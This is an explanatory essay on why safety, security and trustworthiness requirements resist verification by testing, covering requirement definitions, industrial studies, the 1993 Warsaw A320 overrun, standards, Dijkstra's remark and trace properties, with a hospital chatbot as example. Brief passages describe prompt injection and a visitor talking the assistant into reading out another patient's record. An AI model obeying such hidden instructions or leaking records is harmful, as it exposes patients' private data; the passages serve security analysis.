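# Non-functional requirements such as safety, security and trustworthiness, and why no single test can verify them

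## Functional and non-functional requirements

A requirement is a condition that a system must meet, stated in terms of what people need from it. Engineers usually divide requirements into functional and non-functional ones. A functional requirement concerns what the system does in response to given inputs, such as a cash machine paying out the amount the customer typed in. A non-functional requirement concerns a quality of the system or a constraint on it, such as its speed, safety, security or the operating system it has to run on. Textbooks and standards have used this division for decades, and a belief has grown up with it that engineers can test functions but cannot really test qualities. In lecture slides, the computer scientist Lawrence Chung quotes a definition, attributed to the engineers' professional body IEEE, that reflects this belief: "Nonfunctional requirements are difficult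 to test".

Safety, security and trustworthiness are hard to verify by testing, and more diligent testers do not remove the difficulty. But many other non-functional requirements are easy to test, and some functional requirements cannot be verified by any amount of testing.

### The hospital assistant and the basic terms

Suppose a hospital wants an assistant built on a language model, which is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to write replies in ordinary language. Patients write to the assistant, and it answers their questions, reads their records and books their appointments. The staff write down what they need:

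- When a patient asks for an appointment, the assistant offers free slots from the clinic's calendar and books the one the patient picks.
- It replies within two seconds on average.
- It runs on the hospital's own servers.
- It never shows one patient's record to another patient.
- It gives no advice that exposes a patient to an unacceptable risk of harm.

The booking rule is functional. Most definitions would class the others as non-functional because they concern speed, where the software can run, security and safety. An organised collection of requirements like this one is called a specification.

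Verification means checking that a system meets its stated requirements, by test, measurement, analysis, inspection or proof. Validation means checking that the stated requirements are the ones people need. A system can pass verification but fail validation. For example, if nobody wrote down that deaf patients need a slot with an interpreter present, the assistant can pass every check against the specification and still not meet those patients' needs.

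A test, in the strict sense, runs the system on chosen inputs and compares the outcome with what should happen. The oracle is whatever decides whether the outcome was right. For the booking rule, the oracle is a few lines of code that check the calendar. For a patient's question about chest pain, there is no single correct wording to compare with. A nurse could judge each reply, but that is slow, and two nurses may disagree. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of testing methods, classifies language models as "oracle-deficient systems" for this reason and recommends metamorphic testing, in which the tester compares replies to related inputs. For example, a patient who asks the same question in different words should get the same advice. This method can detect when an assistant contradicts itself, but not when it gives the same wrong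 advice both times.

Acceptance is the decision by a buyer, operator or regulator that a system may go into use. *Glossary of Requirements Engineering Terminology* (Glinz, 2025), the standard glossary for a professional certificate in the field, defines it slightly differently, as the process of assessing whether a system satisfies all its requirements. If every requirement had a decisive check, the two definitions would be equivalent, because the results would determine whether the hospital accepted the system. If a requirement is still open after all the checks, someone at the hospital has to decide whether the system may go into use anyway.

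### What the definitions disagree about

Authors mostly agree on what functional requirements are. In *On Non-Functional Requirements* (2007), Glinz found two definitions that largely coincide. One is based on functions ("what the product must do"), and the other on behaviour, meaning inputs, outputs and the relations between them. The definitions differ on timing. When a system responds is part of its behaviour, but most authors classify timing as performance, and performance as non-functional.

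There is less agreement on the definition of non-functional requirements. Glinz compared thirteen entries from textbooks, theses, standards and the web. Two of them, both IEEE standards, list categories of requirement without defining the term. The others use the same few words (property, attribute, quality, constraint, performance) in different senses. Jacobson, Booch and Rumbaugh count constraints among a system's properties, while Wiegers and Antón keep them separate. Mylopoulos, Chung and Nixon write of "global requirements" that apply to the system as a whole, but Jacobson and his co-authors object that most performance requirements apply to one function at a time. Kotonya and Sommerville include rules about the development process, which most of the others leave out. Antón says that non-functional requirements describe the "nonbehavioral aspects" of a system, while Ncube, in a doctoral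 thesis, calls them "behavioral properties". Glinz suspects that Ncube's wording is a writing error and finds it telling that nobody caught it.

The words "quality" and "constraint" are often used to define non-functional requirements, but they cannot distinguish them from functional ones. The quality standard ISO 9000 defines quality as the degree to which a thing's characteristics fulfil requirements, so every requirement is about quality, including the booking rule. Every requirement is also a constraint, because it rules out the designs that fail to meet it. The short definition, "a quality or a constraint", works only because readers already have in mind a list of qualities such as usability, reliability and security.

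### One security requirement in three forms

Glinz's most damaging objection to these definitions is that an engineer can change a requirement's classification by rewording it. His example begins with a general prohibition: "The system shall prevent any unauthorized access to the customer data". This is non-functional under every definition in the collection. It remains non-functional when Glinz restates it as a requirement that the probability of an unauthorised person getting at the data be below 10⁻⁵. He then refines the prohibition into a rule that the database must grant access only to users whose user name and password authorise them. This version is functional because it specifies what the system does with a given input, although it is still a security requirement.

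Rewriting the ban on strangers reading records as a login rule does not solve the testing problem, because the two requirements are not equivalent. Anyone can test the login rule by typing a wrong password and checking whether the database refuses access. But if a hospital receptionist sticks a password to a monitor, a visitor can copy it and open a stranger's file. This breaks the ban even though the login rule works as specified. The assistant creates another route because it reads records on patients' behalf, and a visitor who persuades it to read out somebody else's file may never see a login screen. The login rule is testable only because it leaves out part of the original need. Showing that no stranger reads the records also requires an argument about all the other ways in.

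The login rule is also harder to test than it looks, because the word "only" makes it a claim about every request that could ever reach the database. A tester who spends an afternoon trying wrong passwords checks only a small fraction of those requests.

The numerical version has a different weakness. A probability of success depends on which attempts are counted, and these could come from bored visitors guessing passwords or from a criminal group with months to work. The figure of 10⁻⁵ has no defined meaning until someone specifies who the attackers are and what means they have.

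### Matching the form to the check

Two years earlier, in *Rethinking the Notion of Non-Functional Requirements* (2005), Glinz had concluded from this kind of case that how a requirement can be verified depends mainly on the form in which it is written. He distinguished four forms.

| Form | What the requirement contains | Example | How to verify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational | Actions to perform or data to provide | The system adds up all applicable tax deductions | Review, test or formal verification (mathematical proof) |
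| Quantitative | A measurable property | Response time is below one second on average | Measurement, on a scale that at least ranks the results |
| Qualitative | A goal | Casual users find the system easy to use | No direct check. Users judge the finished system or a prototype, or engineers check sub-goals or substitute measures |
| Declarative | A description of a required feature | The system runs on Linux | Review |

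Most people would put "the assistant gives safe advice" in the qualitative row, which offers little assurance. A substitute measure might be the share of replies that a panel of doctors rates as safe. Glinz says such measures are "(hopefully)" highly correlated with the original requirement, so the correlation is not guaranteed. The panel's ratings apply to patients only to the extent that the questions put to the panel resemble the questions patients ask.

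One response is to ban the vague forms altogether. *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (2026), which develops a way to test language models against their own documentation, cites work by Femmer and colleagues that lists "non-verifiable terms" among the "requirements smells", or signs of a badly written requirement. Gilb, whose views Glinz discusses, goes further and argues that every quality should be quantified and that a phrase like "high usability" is a false requirement. This is excellent advice for response time, but it doesn't help with the 10⁻⁵ example, which is already fully quantitative. The table prescribes measurement for that example, but stating a number does not provide a way to measure it.

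In the later paper, Glinz explains that performance is the easy case because everybody agrees to measure it in units of time, volume, and volume per unit of time. No other quality has generally agreed measures, so the people who want it must first agree on how to measure it.

### Sorting requirements by concern

In his 2005 paper, Glinz proposed dropping the words "functional" and "non-functional". He instead described each requirement along four dimensions: its kind (function, data, performance, specific quality or constraint), its form, whether the system can meet it by degrees, and its role (whether it prescribes something for the system, records a rule of the surrounding world or assumes something about how people will act). By 2007 he had found this too radical, because practitioners want to separate functions from everything else and need names for the two groups.

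So the second proposal keeps the old words and ties them to purpose. A requirement belongs to the concern for whose sake somebody stated it. Glinz turns this into a series of questions, which the analyst must ask in order, stopping at the first yes. Did we state this requirement because we need to specify

1. some of the system's behaviour, its data, its input or its reaction to input? Then it is functional.
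2. limits on timing, speed, data volume or throughput? Then it is a performance requirement.
3. a specific quality that the system or a component must have? Then it is a specific quality requirement.
4. any other restriction on what the system does or how, or a solution fixed in advance? Then it is a constraint.

A non-functional requirement is "an attribute of or a constraint on a system", where the attributes are performance requirements and specific quality requirements. Requirements on the project or the development process are excluded from the start.

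The scheme improves on the popular rule that functional requirements concern what a system does and non-functional ones how it does it. Glinz's counterexample to that rule comes from particle physics, where detectors produce enormous amounts of data in real time. A physicist asked what a detector's software has to do would probably answer first that it has to cope with the data, which is a performance requirement even though it answers a "what" question.

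It also gives a requirement the same label however it is worded. The prohibition, the probability and the login rule all exist for security, so all three are specific quality requirements. However, the analyst has to know why each requirement was written. Someone who finds the login rule in an old document, with no record of its purpose, will probably answer yes to the question about behaviour and stop there.

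Glinz classifies a requirement by its purpose, but says that the way to verify it depends on its form. If purpose and form can vary separately, knowing that a requirement is non-functional is not enough to know whether a test can verify it, though Glinz does not dwell on this consequence. His 2025 glossary is consistent with it. There he defines a non-functional requirement as a quality requirement or a constraint, and now treats performance as a branch of quality. He also notes under both "safety" and "security" that such requirements may be stated either as qualities or in terms of functions.

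### What industrial specifications contain

Glinz argued from definitions and invented examples. *Are "Non-functional" Requirements really Non-functional?* (Eckhardt, Vogelsang and Méndez Fernández, 2016) instead examines 11 specifications from 5 companies, for systems in finance, railways, traffic management, travel, car manufacturing and building management. The specifications contained 1,841 requirements, and 346 of these had a label such as "non-functional", "quality" or the name of a specific quality. The researchers discarded 56 that were out of scope or too vague to understand, split 97 compound ones into 337, used only part of another 76 and kept 117 unchanged, which left 530 to classify.

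The researchers classified each requirement using a distinction from the computer scientist Broy, who avoids the terms "functional" and "non-functional" and asks whether a requirement describes how a system behaves or how its builders represent it, for instance in which programming language. Of the 530 requirements, 396 (74.7%) described behaviour and 134 (25.3%) described representation. Among those describing behaviour, 273 (51.5% of the total) covered behaviour that an outsider could observe at the system's interface, and the other 123 covered behaviour inside the system. The 530 included 117 that amounted to ordinary functional requirements under the wrong heading.

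The 104 security requirements differed from those in other categories. Many only referred to a standard or a security class. Of the remaining security requirements, 54% described externally visible behaviour, such as authenticating users, 39% described internal behaviour, such as encrypting traffic between components, and 7% described representation.

Eckhardt and colleagues conclude that most requirements labelled "non-functional" are functional, and that testers could have written system tests for almost 51.5% of their sample. This matters because companies tend to test requirements with that label less thoroughly. However, the sample is small, and confidentiality agreements prevent others from rechecking it. In a pilot study, raters working independently agreed so rarely that the researchers had to rebuild the classification scheme. Two of the researchers then classified all the requirements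 together, discussing each case. Their classifications also depended on wording, the problem Glinz raised. They counted "The system shall authenticate the user" as external behaviour and "The system shall contain an authentication component" as internal.

A larger problem is that a requirement can describe behaviour without a test being able to settle whether the system meets it. One of the study's examples of observable behaviour is a requirement that the average time between failures exceed some number of hours. A tester can switch the system on and wait, but if the number is large enough, the project will end before the test does. The security examples include a bare demand for "an authentication mechanism", and a tester can confirm in a minute that one exists without learning whether it keeps anybody out. The 51.5% figure is therefore best read as the share of requirements for which a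 test makes sense, and the share that tests could decide must be lower. The companies also rarely made their reliance on chance explicit, as only 18 of the 396 behavioural requirements mentioned probabilities.

The same three researchers surveyed 103 practitioners in February 2016 and reported the results in *On the Distinction of Functional and Quality Requirements in Practice* (Eckhardt, Vogelsang and Méndez Fernández, 2016). Of the respondents, 88% said they document quality requirements (the researchers' term for non-functional requirements on the product itself), and 85% of those keep them separate from functional requirements. One respondent said that test cases follow quite easily from functional requirements, but that no method exists for deriving them from quality requirements. Another said that separate specialists run the performance and load tests.

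*Views on Quality Requirements in Academia and Practice* (Vogelsang, Eckhardt and colleagues, 2020) reports how respondents to the same survey reacted to 21 statements drawn from research papers, including "Most QR types are difficult to test properly" and "Testing QRs is impossible" (QR means quality requirement). Respondents with more than three years' experience were much more likely to disagree with both, and for the second statement the odds shifted by a factor of almost 28. However, about 93% of the sample had that much experience, so the comparison rests on about seven people who had less. A less striking result may be more informative. The more important security was in respondents' projects, the more likely they were to agree that testing quality requirements is impossible.

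The statement about impossibility goes back to interviews that Borg and colleagues held at two Swedish software organisations and published in 2003. As Eckhardt and colleagues summarise that study, testing becomes time-consuming or even impossible when the requirement uses terms that nobody can measure. The survey item left out the condition about unmeasurable terms.

### Goals that a system meets well enough

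An older line of research starts from the premise that non-functional requirements should not be judged by a yes-or-no verdict. In 1992 Mylopoulos, Chung and Nixon published a framework for designing systems around these requirements. *The NFR Framework in Action*, a chapter of the book that the three later wrote with Yu, applies the framework to a system for credit card accounts.

The developer writes each quality, such as "secure accounts", as a soft goal, meaning a goal that a design can meet to a greater or lesser degree, and then breaks it down into more specific goals. Accounts are secure if their integrity, confidentiality and availability are all protected. Authorising access to account information helps confidentiality, and it requires identifying users, authenticating them and checking their access against eligibility rules. These goals are specific enough for a programmer to build,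 and any one of several methods will do for authentication, such as a PIN code, a comparison of signatures or a second proof of identity.

The diagram also records how choices interfere with one another. Asking for a second proof of identity makes the system less pleasant to use. Checking eligibility slows responses down, but the developer in the example accepts this, noting that "Optimized validation will not hurt response time much." The developer then ticks the chosen techniques and crosses out the rejected ones. A helpful link passes a tick up to the goal above, while a harmful link turns it into a cross. A goal that needs several sub-goals succeeds only if all of them do. The procedure is only partly automatic, and the developer can step in at any point.

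A tick at the top means the design is good enough. The authors borrow Herbert Simon's word "satisficing", which means settling on a solution that is good enough though perhaps not the best. They think this suits non-functional requirements because meeting them is often a matter of degree.

This describes well how engineers justify a design. A developer judged that comparing signatures helps to authenticate people, that authentication helps confidentiality, and so on up the tree, and wrote the judgements down so that a colleague can challenge each one. Nobody tested whether the accounts were secure. Treating a requirement as met to some degree suits some qualities better than others. If replies take three seconds when the hospital hoped for two, it has most of what it wanted. But even signature checks that work very well do little for confidentiality if a thief can take the backup tapes, and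 the tree has no branch for a route that the developer did not think of.

Functional requirements can also be soft. Glinz gives the example that a system "shall monitor all essential events", which it can meet by degrees because people will differ over which events are essential. A non-functional requirement such as response time is usually soft in a user interface but can be absolute in a real-time controller, where a late answer counts as a failure. For a soft requirement, Glinz follows Gilb in recommending that two levels be written down, the planned one and the lowest acceptable one. The hospital can easily do that for reply times. It has to do something similar for patients harmed by bad advice, because safety means freedom from unacceptable risk and somebody has to say what is unacceptable, though few hospital managers would want to publish the figure.

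### What makes a requirement hard to test

Knowing whether a requirement is labelled functional or non-functional tells us little about how hard it is to test. Response time, for example, is non-functional under nearly every definition, yet the hospital can test it in a morning. Someone sends the assistant a few thousand typical messages at a typical rate, times the replies and takes the average. Some statistical uncertainty remains, but sending more messages reduces it.

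The requirement that a program sort every list correctly is functional, and it has a perfect oracle, which checks that no item is smaller than the one before it and that the output contains exactly the items that went in. Yet there are 2³²⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁶, different lists of ten 32-bit numbers, and the requirement covers longer lists too. A program that goes wrong only on lists of more than a million items will pass every test on shorter ones. Testing therefore can't establish that the program meets the requirement, though a mathematical proof might.

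The sorting requirement is hard to verify because it covers every case. One badly sorted list refutes it, but no number of well-sorted lists can prove it. The same problem arises with response times when a requirement covers every input. Eckhardt and colleagues mention a requirement that a system react to every input within 10 milliseconds. A tester can measure this with the same clock used for an average response time, but a single slow reply refutes it, even after a million fast ones. Words like "never", "always", "any" and "only" have this effect wherever they appear, and many functional requirements imply one without stating it. The booking rule, for example, means that the assistant books the right slot every time. Hospitals accept that tests can't prove this because a wrong booking can usually be corrected with a phone call.

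The average response time over typical messages is useful because tomorrow's patients will resemble today's, but someone who wants the assistant to fail has no reason to send typical messages. A saboteur can flood it with long requests until real patients wait for minutes, even if the two seconds measured in testing was accurate for typical use. An attacker who wants to steal records will look for a request that the testers left out.

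Safety also depends on the setting. Advice to wait and see a doctor in the morning is sensible for most rashes but can be fatal for chest pain. An assistant's good record in a dermatology clinic is therefore weak evidence that it will be safe in an emergency department, even if its code is unchanged. Harm arises from the interaction between the system and the people around it, so a test that leaves those people out, or replaces them with different ones, does not measure how safe the system is in that setting.

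All of this applies to the rule that the assistant never shows one patient's record to another. The rule covers every conversation the assistant will ever have, some people will try to break it, and who may see what depends on the hospital. For example, a parent may read a small child's file but perhaps not a teenager's. The rule could be rewritten as a functional requirement that the assistant open a record only after checking the reader's permission, but all of these difficulties would remain.

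## Safety, security and trustworthiness

The hospital wants an assistant that neither harms patients nor leaks their records, and its managers would probably sum this up by asking for one they can trust. Safety, security and trustworthiness are different qualities, and evidence that a system has one may not be evidence that it has another.

### Safety as tolerable risk

ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide from two international standards bodies for people who write standards, defines safety as freedom from risk "which is not tolerable". Every product carries some risk, so the guide calls it a misunderstanding to take "safe" to mean that nothing bad can happen, as most people do. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, and harm means injury, damage to health, or damage to property or the environment. What is tolerable depends on the context and on "the current values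 of society". The guide discourages using "safe" and "safety" as adjectives, and recommends "protective helmet" over "safety helmet", for example.

The first edition, also from ISO/IEC, had the plainer wording "Freedom from unacceptable risk of harm", and the current one treats "acceptable" and "tolerable" as synonyms. Since the context matters so much, it belongs in the definition: safety is freedom from unacceptable risk of harm when people use a system in a stated setting. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm under some conditions. An assistant that is about to recommend a dose without knowing the patient's weight is in a hazardous state, even if the patient turns out to be an adult of ordinary build and nothing happens. (The "trace safety property" of program theory is something else, a condition that some bad event never occurs in any run, whether or not the event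 could hurt anyone.)

Other definitions of safety are narrower or broader. Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004), in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, define it as the "absence of catastrophic consequences on the user(s) and the environment", where a catastrophe does harm vastly greater than the benefit of the working service. A bruise from an automatic door would not qualify. The aerospace engineer Leveson, in *A True Sociotechnical Approach to Safety in Complex Systems*, counts every kind of loss, including a delayed product launch and a damaged reputation. ISO/IEC's *Trustworthiness* (2022), a vocabulary of 15 qualities and some supporting terms, defines safety without mentioning risk and requires that the system never endanger life, health, property or the environment "under defined conditions". A supplier who defines those conditions narrowly enough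 can meet this requirement with a fairly dangerous product.

### Reliability is a different quality

Reliability is the ability to perform as required for a stated time under stated conditions. An unreliable system can still be safe if nobody's life depends on it. A lawnmower that never starts is unreliable, but its blades can't injure anyone. An ambulance that never starts is dangerous because it is unreliable. Similarly, an assistant that refuses every medical question may be safe if patients call a doctor instead, but dangerous if they don't seek help.

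An accident in Warsaw illustrates the opposite combination. On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 with 70 people on board landed in heavy rain as a storm front crossed the airport. Two earlier crews had reported windshear, a sudden change in the wind, so the pilots added about 20 knots to their approach speed. They also had a tailwind well above the permitted 10 knots. They banked slightly to the right against the crosswind, so the right main wheels touched the runway first, 770 metres from its start. The flight recorder registered the left wheels on the ground nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres.

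The aircraft had three means of slowing down, and each had its own conditions:

- The ground spoilers, panels on the wings that destroy lift, would extend only if the shock absorbers on both main legs were compressed, which took a load of at least 6,300 kg on each, or if the wheels on both sides were turning faster than 72 knots.
- The thrust reversers needed both shock absorbers compressed.
- The wheel brakes needed the wheels on both sides to be turning fast enough.

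Such conditions make sense because a reverser that deploys in flight can bring an aircraft down. But for those nine seconds the left leg carried too little weight, and the crew could not override the lock on the spoilers and reversers. The spoilers and reversers began to work once the left leg was compressed, and the brakes took hold about four seconds later. By then too little of the 2,800-metre runway remained for the aircraft to stop. It ran off the end at 72 knots and hit an embankment 90 metres further on, and a pilot and a passenger died.

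The braking logic worked as designed. It would have passed a test that simulated one compressed and one uncompressed landing gear leg and checked that the spoilers stayed down.

Whether the logic was reliable depends on what counts as a failure. For Leveson, a component that satisfies its requirements has not failed, so the logic was reliable even though the landing was unsafe. Avižienis and colleagues judge failure against the system's intended function, so for them a system that follows a faulty specification has failed. They add that people may recognise such a failure only from its consequences. The disagreement is partly about terminology, but it matters to testers because a test that uses the specification as its oracle cannot detect a fault in the specification.

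### Safe parts in an unsafe whole

In MIT News' *Q&A with Nancy Leveson*, Leveson complains that engineers are taught that reliability and safety are the same thing. She thinks this assumption comes from older electromechanical machines, which were simple enough to test exhaustively. Their makers could remove design errors before anyone used them, so only broken parts and operators' mistakes caused accidents. Systems with a lot of software cannot be tested exhaustively, and accidents increasingly come from interactions among components that all meet their requirements.

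Leveson (2012), in *Engineering a Safer World*, calls safety "a system property, not a component property", and high reliability "neither necessary nor sufficient" for it. *System safety engineering* (2014), an essay on the book, summarises the underlying claim that technical failures rarely come from a single component and usually come from several incidents combined with unintended interactions. In *Is There a Direct Correlation Between Reliability & Safety?*, a reliability specialist with over 30 years in the field accepts that a reliable operation can be unsafe but maintains that reliability and safety tend to go together. Both views can be right, but a correlation across many plants doesn't help an engineer decide about one braking system.

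The rest of the Warsaw record fits Leveson's account. The investigators blamed the crew's decisions and named the braking design and gaps in the operations manual as contributing factors. They also found that

- the broadcast weather report used averaged winds and predicted no significant change;
- the airline's manual allowed 20 knots of extra speed where the manufacturer's allowed 15, and gave no method for working out how much more runway that would take;
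- three tyres had worn treads;
- the published description of the airport left out the embankment.

Even the manual from which the crew learned about the brakes was imperfect. Ladkin's *Airbus A320 Braking as Predicate-Action Diagrams* translated the manual's description into formal diagrams, which helped to identify ambiguities and omissions.

One repair is to release the spoilers and reversers when only one landing gear leg is compressed, but this looser condition is easier to meet by mistake in the air. The ISO/IEC guide warns against reducing one risk in a way that creates another intolerable one. The right condition depends on how pilots land in crosswinds and how long runways are, so nobody can choose it by studying the logic alone.

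NIST's *Engineering Trustworthy Secure Systems* (2022), a guide from the US standards agency, quotes John Thomas, then president of a professional body for systems engineers. Thomas said that safe parts make a system safer, but that they must also interact safely for the system to be truly safe. He criticized systems engineers' habit of handing safety over to specialists, who then concentrate on the parts.

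In *Safety-III*, Leveson (2026) calls for healthcare to adopt the system view that aviation already uses. A hospital could need it if, for example, the assistant tells anyone with urgent symptoms to ring the nurses' line, and at night a recording on that line tells callers to message the assistant. Each instruction is sensible on its own, but together they send a patient with chest pain back and forth without help. The system view leaves unclear where the system ends. At Warsaw, it would have to include the weather service and the embankment, and a company that sells only the brakes controls neither.

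### An opponent who chooses the inputs

Security is the ability to protect information and services against people who try to misuse them. An attacker, unlike a storm, would study the braking logic to find the worst moment to strike.

*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) illustrates the difference between safety and security with a message from Alice to Bob. To protect it against noise on the line, Alice adds a checksum, a short number that she computes from the text. Bob repeats the calculation, and if the results differ, he knows the message was garbled. If noise scrambles the text at random, a 32-bit checksum misses about one case in four billion. But an eavesdropper who rewrites the message can compute a new checksum to match, and Bob will never detect the change, so the checksum's record against noise is no evidence that it protects against tampering. For that, Alice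 needs a code that depends on a secret key she shares with Bob.

By convention, security has three components, which Avižienis and colleagues define roughly as follows:

- Confidentiality is the absence of unauthorised disclosure. A stranger who reads a patient's file breaks it.
- Integrity is the absence of unauthorised alterations, such as someone deleting an allergy from the file.
- Availability is readiness to give correct service to those entitled to it. A saboteur who floods the assistant with requests attacks this.

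Accidents can also damage all three. Avižienis and colleagues mention an attacker who heats a computer's memory with a hairdryer to cause errors that get past the software's protections. A broken fan could overheat the same chip, but only the attacker is trying to cause particular errors.

Because safety and security failures can cause damage that looks the same, each discipline has tended to define itself broadly enough to include the other. NIST defines security as "freedom from the conditions that can cause a loss of assets with unacceptable consequences", and modelled the wording on a definition of safety because connected machines can no longer be safe without being secure, or secure without being safe. On that definition, a flooded server room is a security problem. Leveson's definition of safety covers intentional losses, which makes a burglary a safety problem. The broad definitions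 may suit a manager who has to prevent all of these losses, but a tester needs to know whether an attacker is choosing the inputs, because that determines how much confidence a good test record justifies.

Misuse doesn't always involve an attacker. Under the ISO/IEC guide, designers should plan for "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which comes from predictable human behaviour. For example, a tired father who uses his own account to describe his daughter's symptoms may get advice meant for an adult, and preventing that is a matter of safety.

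### The door that must open and stay shut

Safety and security can require opposite things of the same device. In a fire, everyone inside a building must be able to get out, so an electromagnetic lock usually releases when the alarm sounds. An intruder who knows this can set off the alarm and walk in. The fire release and the lock can each pass their own tests, and testers will find the weakness only if they consider the alarm as a way in. A bar that opens the door only from the inside solves the problem for most rooms, but not for a maternity ward, where staff also have to stop anyone leaving with somebody else's baby.

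Avižienis and colleagues list availability as conflicting with both safety and confidentiality. Both conflicts arise with the hospital's records. A doctor treating an unconscious stranger needs the file at once, and the patient could die if strict access rules delay access. An emergency override that opens any file and logs the doctor's name removes that danger, but it also lets a curious employee read a neighbour's file and go unnoticed if nobody checks the log.

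### AI safety and AI security

People who write about AI use the words "safety" and "security" less consistently. Lin and colleagues distinguish them by intent, defining AI safety as the property of avoiding unintended harmful outcomes and AI security as resilience against intentional attacks on a system's data, algorithms or operations. A model that gives wrong medical advice because of gaps in its training has a safety problem. Prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text the model reads to make it ignore its safeguards, is a security problem, though it may lead to a safety failure.

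They contrast this with the *International AI Safety Report* of 2025, which counts preventing the use of AI "for nefarious purposes" as part of safety and keeps "security" for resilience to technical interference, such as cyberattacks or leaks of a model's source code. Lin and colleagues trace this broad use of "safety" to the field's early concern with hypothetical machines far more capable than people, when safety meant protecting humanity from them. The European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025) divides the terms differently, listing confidentiality, integrity and availability under security, but an AI system's protection against disclosure, reverse engineering and misuse under safety.

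Dividing by intent agrees with older engineering usage and helps a tester choose methods, but some misuse is hard to place in either category. Someone who politely asks a model which medicines would kill a relative unnoticed is not attacking its data, algorithms or operations, so the request is hard to class as a security matter. The harm is intended, so it does not fit safety either. Lin and colleagues place much misuse at the intersection of the two fields, while the international report would class it as safety. Under either label, the person is choosing inputs to get a harmful result and will rephrase the question if the model refuses, so the hospital should test for such misuse as it would for an attack.

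### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is an attitude, which Avižienis and colleagues define as "accepted dependence", meaning that someone relies on a system and has judged, perhaps without thinking, that this is acceptable. They may accept it unwillingly if they have no alternative. Patients who can book only through the assistant trust it in this sense, whatever they think of it.

NIST quotes the computer scientist Peter Neumann, who describes a trustworthy system as "simply worthy of being trusted to fulfill whatever critical requirements may be needed". The ISO/IEC vocabulary defines trustworthiness as the ability to meet stakeholders' expectations "in a verifiable way". Suppose two assistants have each run for a year without leaking a record, but only one of the vendors can explain how its product keeps patients' files apart. The other product may be just as good, but the hospital has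 less reason to rely on it. Trustworthiness is therefore the degree to which people can show that a system deserves their reliance. They often do this with an assurance case, which is a structured argument backed by evidence.

Expectations are a weak standard, though, because people may expect too little or the wrong things. NIST adds that requirements must be complete, consistent and correct, as well as demonstrably met. The braking logic at Warsaw demonstrably met its requirements, but the requirements themselves were flawed.

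### Why one score cannot capture it

In 2004, Avižienis and colleagues judged trustworthiness, dependability and two similar concepts "essentially equivalent" in their goals. Recent frameworks use "trustworthiness" much more broadly. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) gives the best-known list of what it covers in AI.

| Framework | What it lists under trustworthiness |
|---|---|
| ISO/IEC (2022), for information technology in general | Accountability, accuracy, authenticity, availability, controllability, integrity, privacy, quality, reliability, resilience, robustness, safety, security, transparency, usability |
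| NIST (2023), for AI | Validity and reliability; safety; security and resilience; accountability and transparency; explainability and interpretability; protection of privacy; fairness, including control of harmful bias |
| European Defence Agency (2025), for military AI | More than 30 properties, including most of the above as well as sustainability, sovereignty and traceability |

The lists also depend on who is in office. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), which contains the seven-part list, carries a notice that the White House told the agency in July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. NIST is preparing a revised version.

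The items on these lists can conflict. NIST gives the example of techniques that protect privacy but make a model less accurate when data are scarce, which can affect how fairly it treats people. NIST also mentions that interpretability can conflict with privacy and with accuracy.

Suppose one assistant stores every conversation for ten years so that investigators can reconstruct mistakes, and another deletes each conversation after a day. A panel gives the storing assistant 9 out of 10 for accountability and 2 for privacy, and the deleting assistant 3 and 7. With equal weights, the storing assistant scores higher, by 5.5 to 5. If privacy gets 60% of the weight, the deleting assistant scores higher, by 5.4 to 4.8. NIST writes that trustworthiness is "only as strong as its weakest characteristics", which suggests comparing each assistant's lowest mark. The deleting assistant is then ahead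 by 3 to 2. NIST accepts that measurement can reveal a trade-off like this but cannot settle it, because the answer depends on people's values.

Even this works only if a panel can assign a number to each characteristic. The European Defence Agency lists five safety properties: self-protection, autonomy, the level of autonomy of weapons, certification and sovereignty. The entry under "metrics" is "None" for all five.

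## What a finite number of test runs can establish

Some requirements are clearly worded and have a reliable oracle. For example, the hospital can require that the assistant open a record only for a person with permission to read it, and a short program can search the log of any conversation for violations. If the testers run 100,000 conversations and the program finds no violation, they know that those conversations met the requirement, but the requirement also covers every conversation they did not run.

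### Dijkstra's remark

The best-known statement of this problem is Edsger Dijkstra's remark in *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970) that testing can be used "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show ...".

He drew the remark from an argument about hardware. His university had a computer with a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit numbers, so there were 2⁵⁴ (about 1.8 × 10¹⁶) possible multiplications. Each took some tens of microseconds, so testing them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. The circuit would perform only a negligible fraction of them in its working life, but nobody could know in advance which ones, so it had to be right on all of them.

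Dijkstra made the same point at a NATO conference in Rome in October 1969 (Buxton and Randell, eds., *Software Engineering Techniques*, 1970). He was disagreeing with another computer scientist, Alan Perlis, who had said that a number of test cases "properly studied will exhaust the testing problem" and that the difficulty was finding the right ones.

Dijkstra's side of the argument uses the same logic as the sorting example. One bad run refutes a claim about every run, but confirming the claim requires every possible run to be good. The reverse is true of claims that something *can* happen. Booking one slot proves that the assistant can book slots, but even after a thousand failed attempts, the next could still succeed.

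The remark is even a little optimistic in implying that tests can reveal any bug, because for some requirements no finite number of runs can show a violation either.

### Traces, bad things and good things

To identify these requirements, computer scientists describe a run as a trace, an infinite sequence of states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. If a run stops, they repeat its last state forever. A system is a set T of traces, one for each way it could run. A trace property is also a set of traces, P, containing all the runs the requirement permits. The system satisfies the property if T ⊆ P, meaning that every run it can produce is permitted. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gives the example of a rule that a system may not write to the network after reading from a file. Anyone with the record of a single run can check whether that run obeys the rule.

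Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, divided such properties into those stating that something bad will not happen and those stating that something good eventually will. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made the division exact:

- P is a **trace safety property** if every trace outside P has a finite beginning that no continuation can bring back into P.
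- P is a **liveness property** if every finite beginning has some continuation that puts the whole trace in P.

The rule about network writes is a trace safety property because once the system has read the file and sent the data, nothing it does later can undo the violation. One finite run in which this happens is enough to refute the claim that the system follows the rule.

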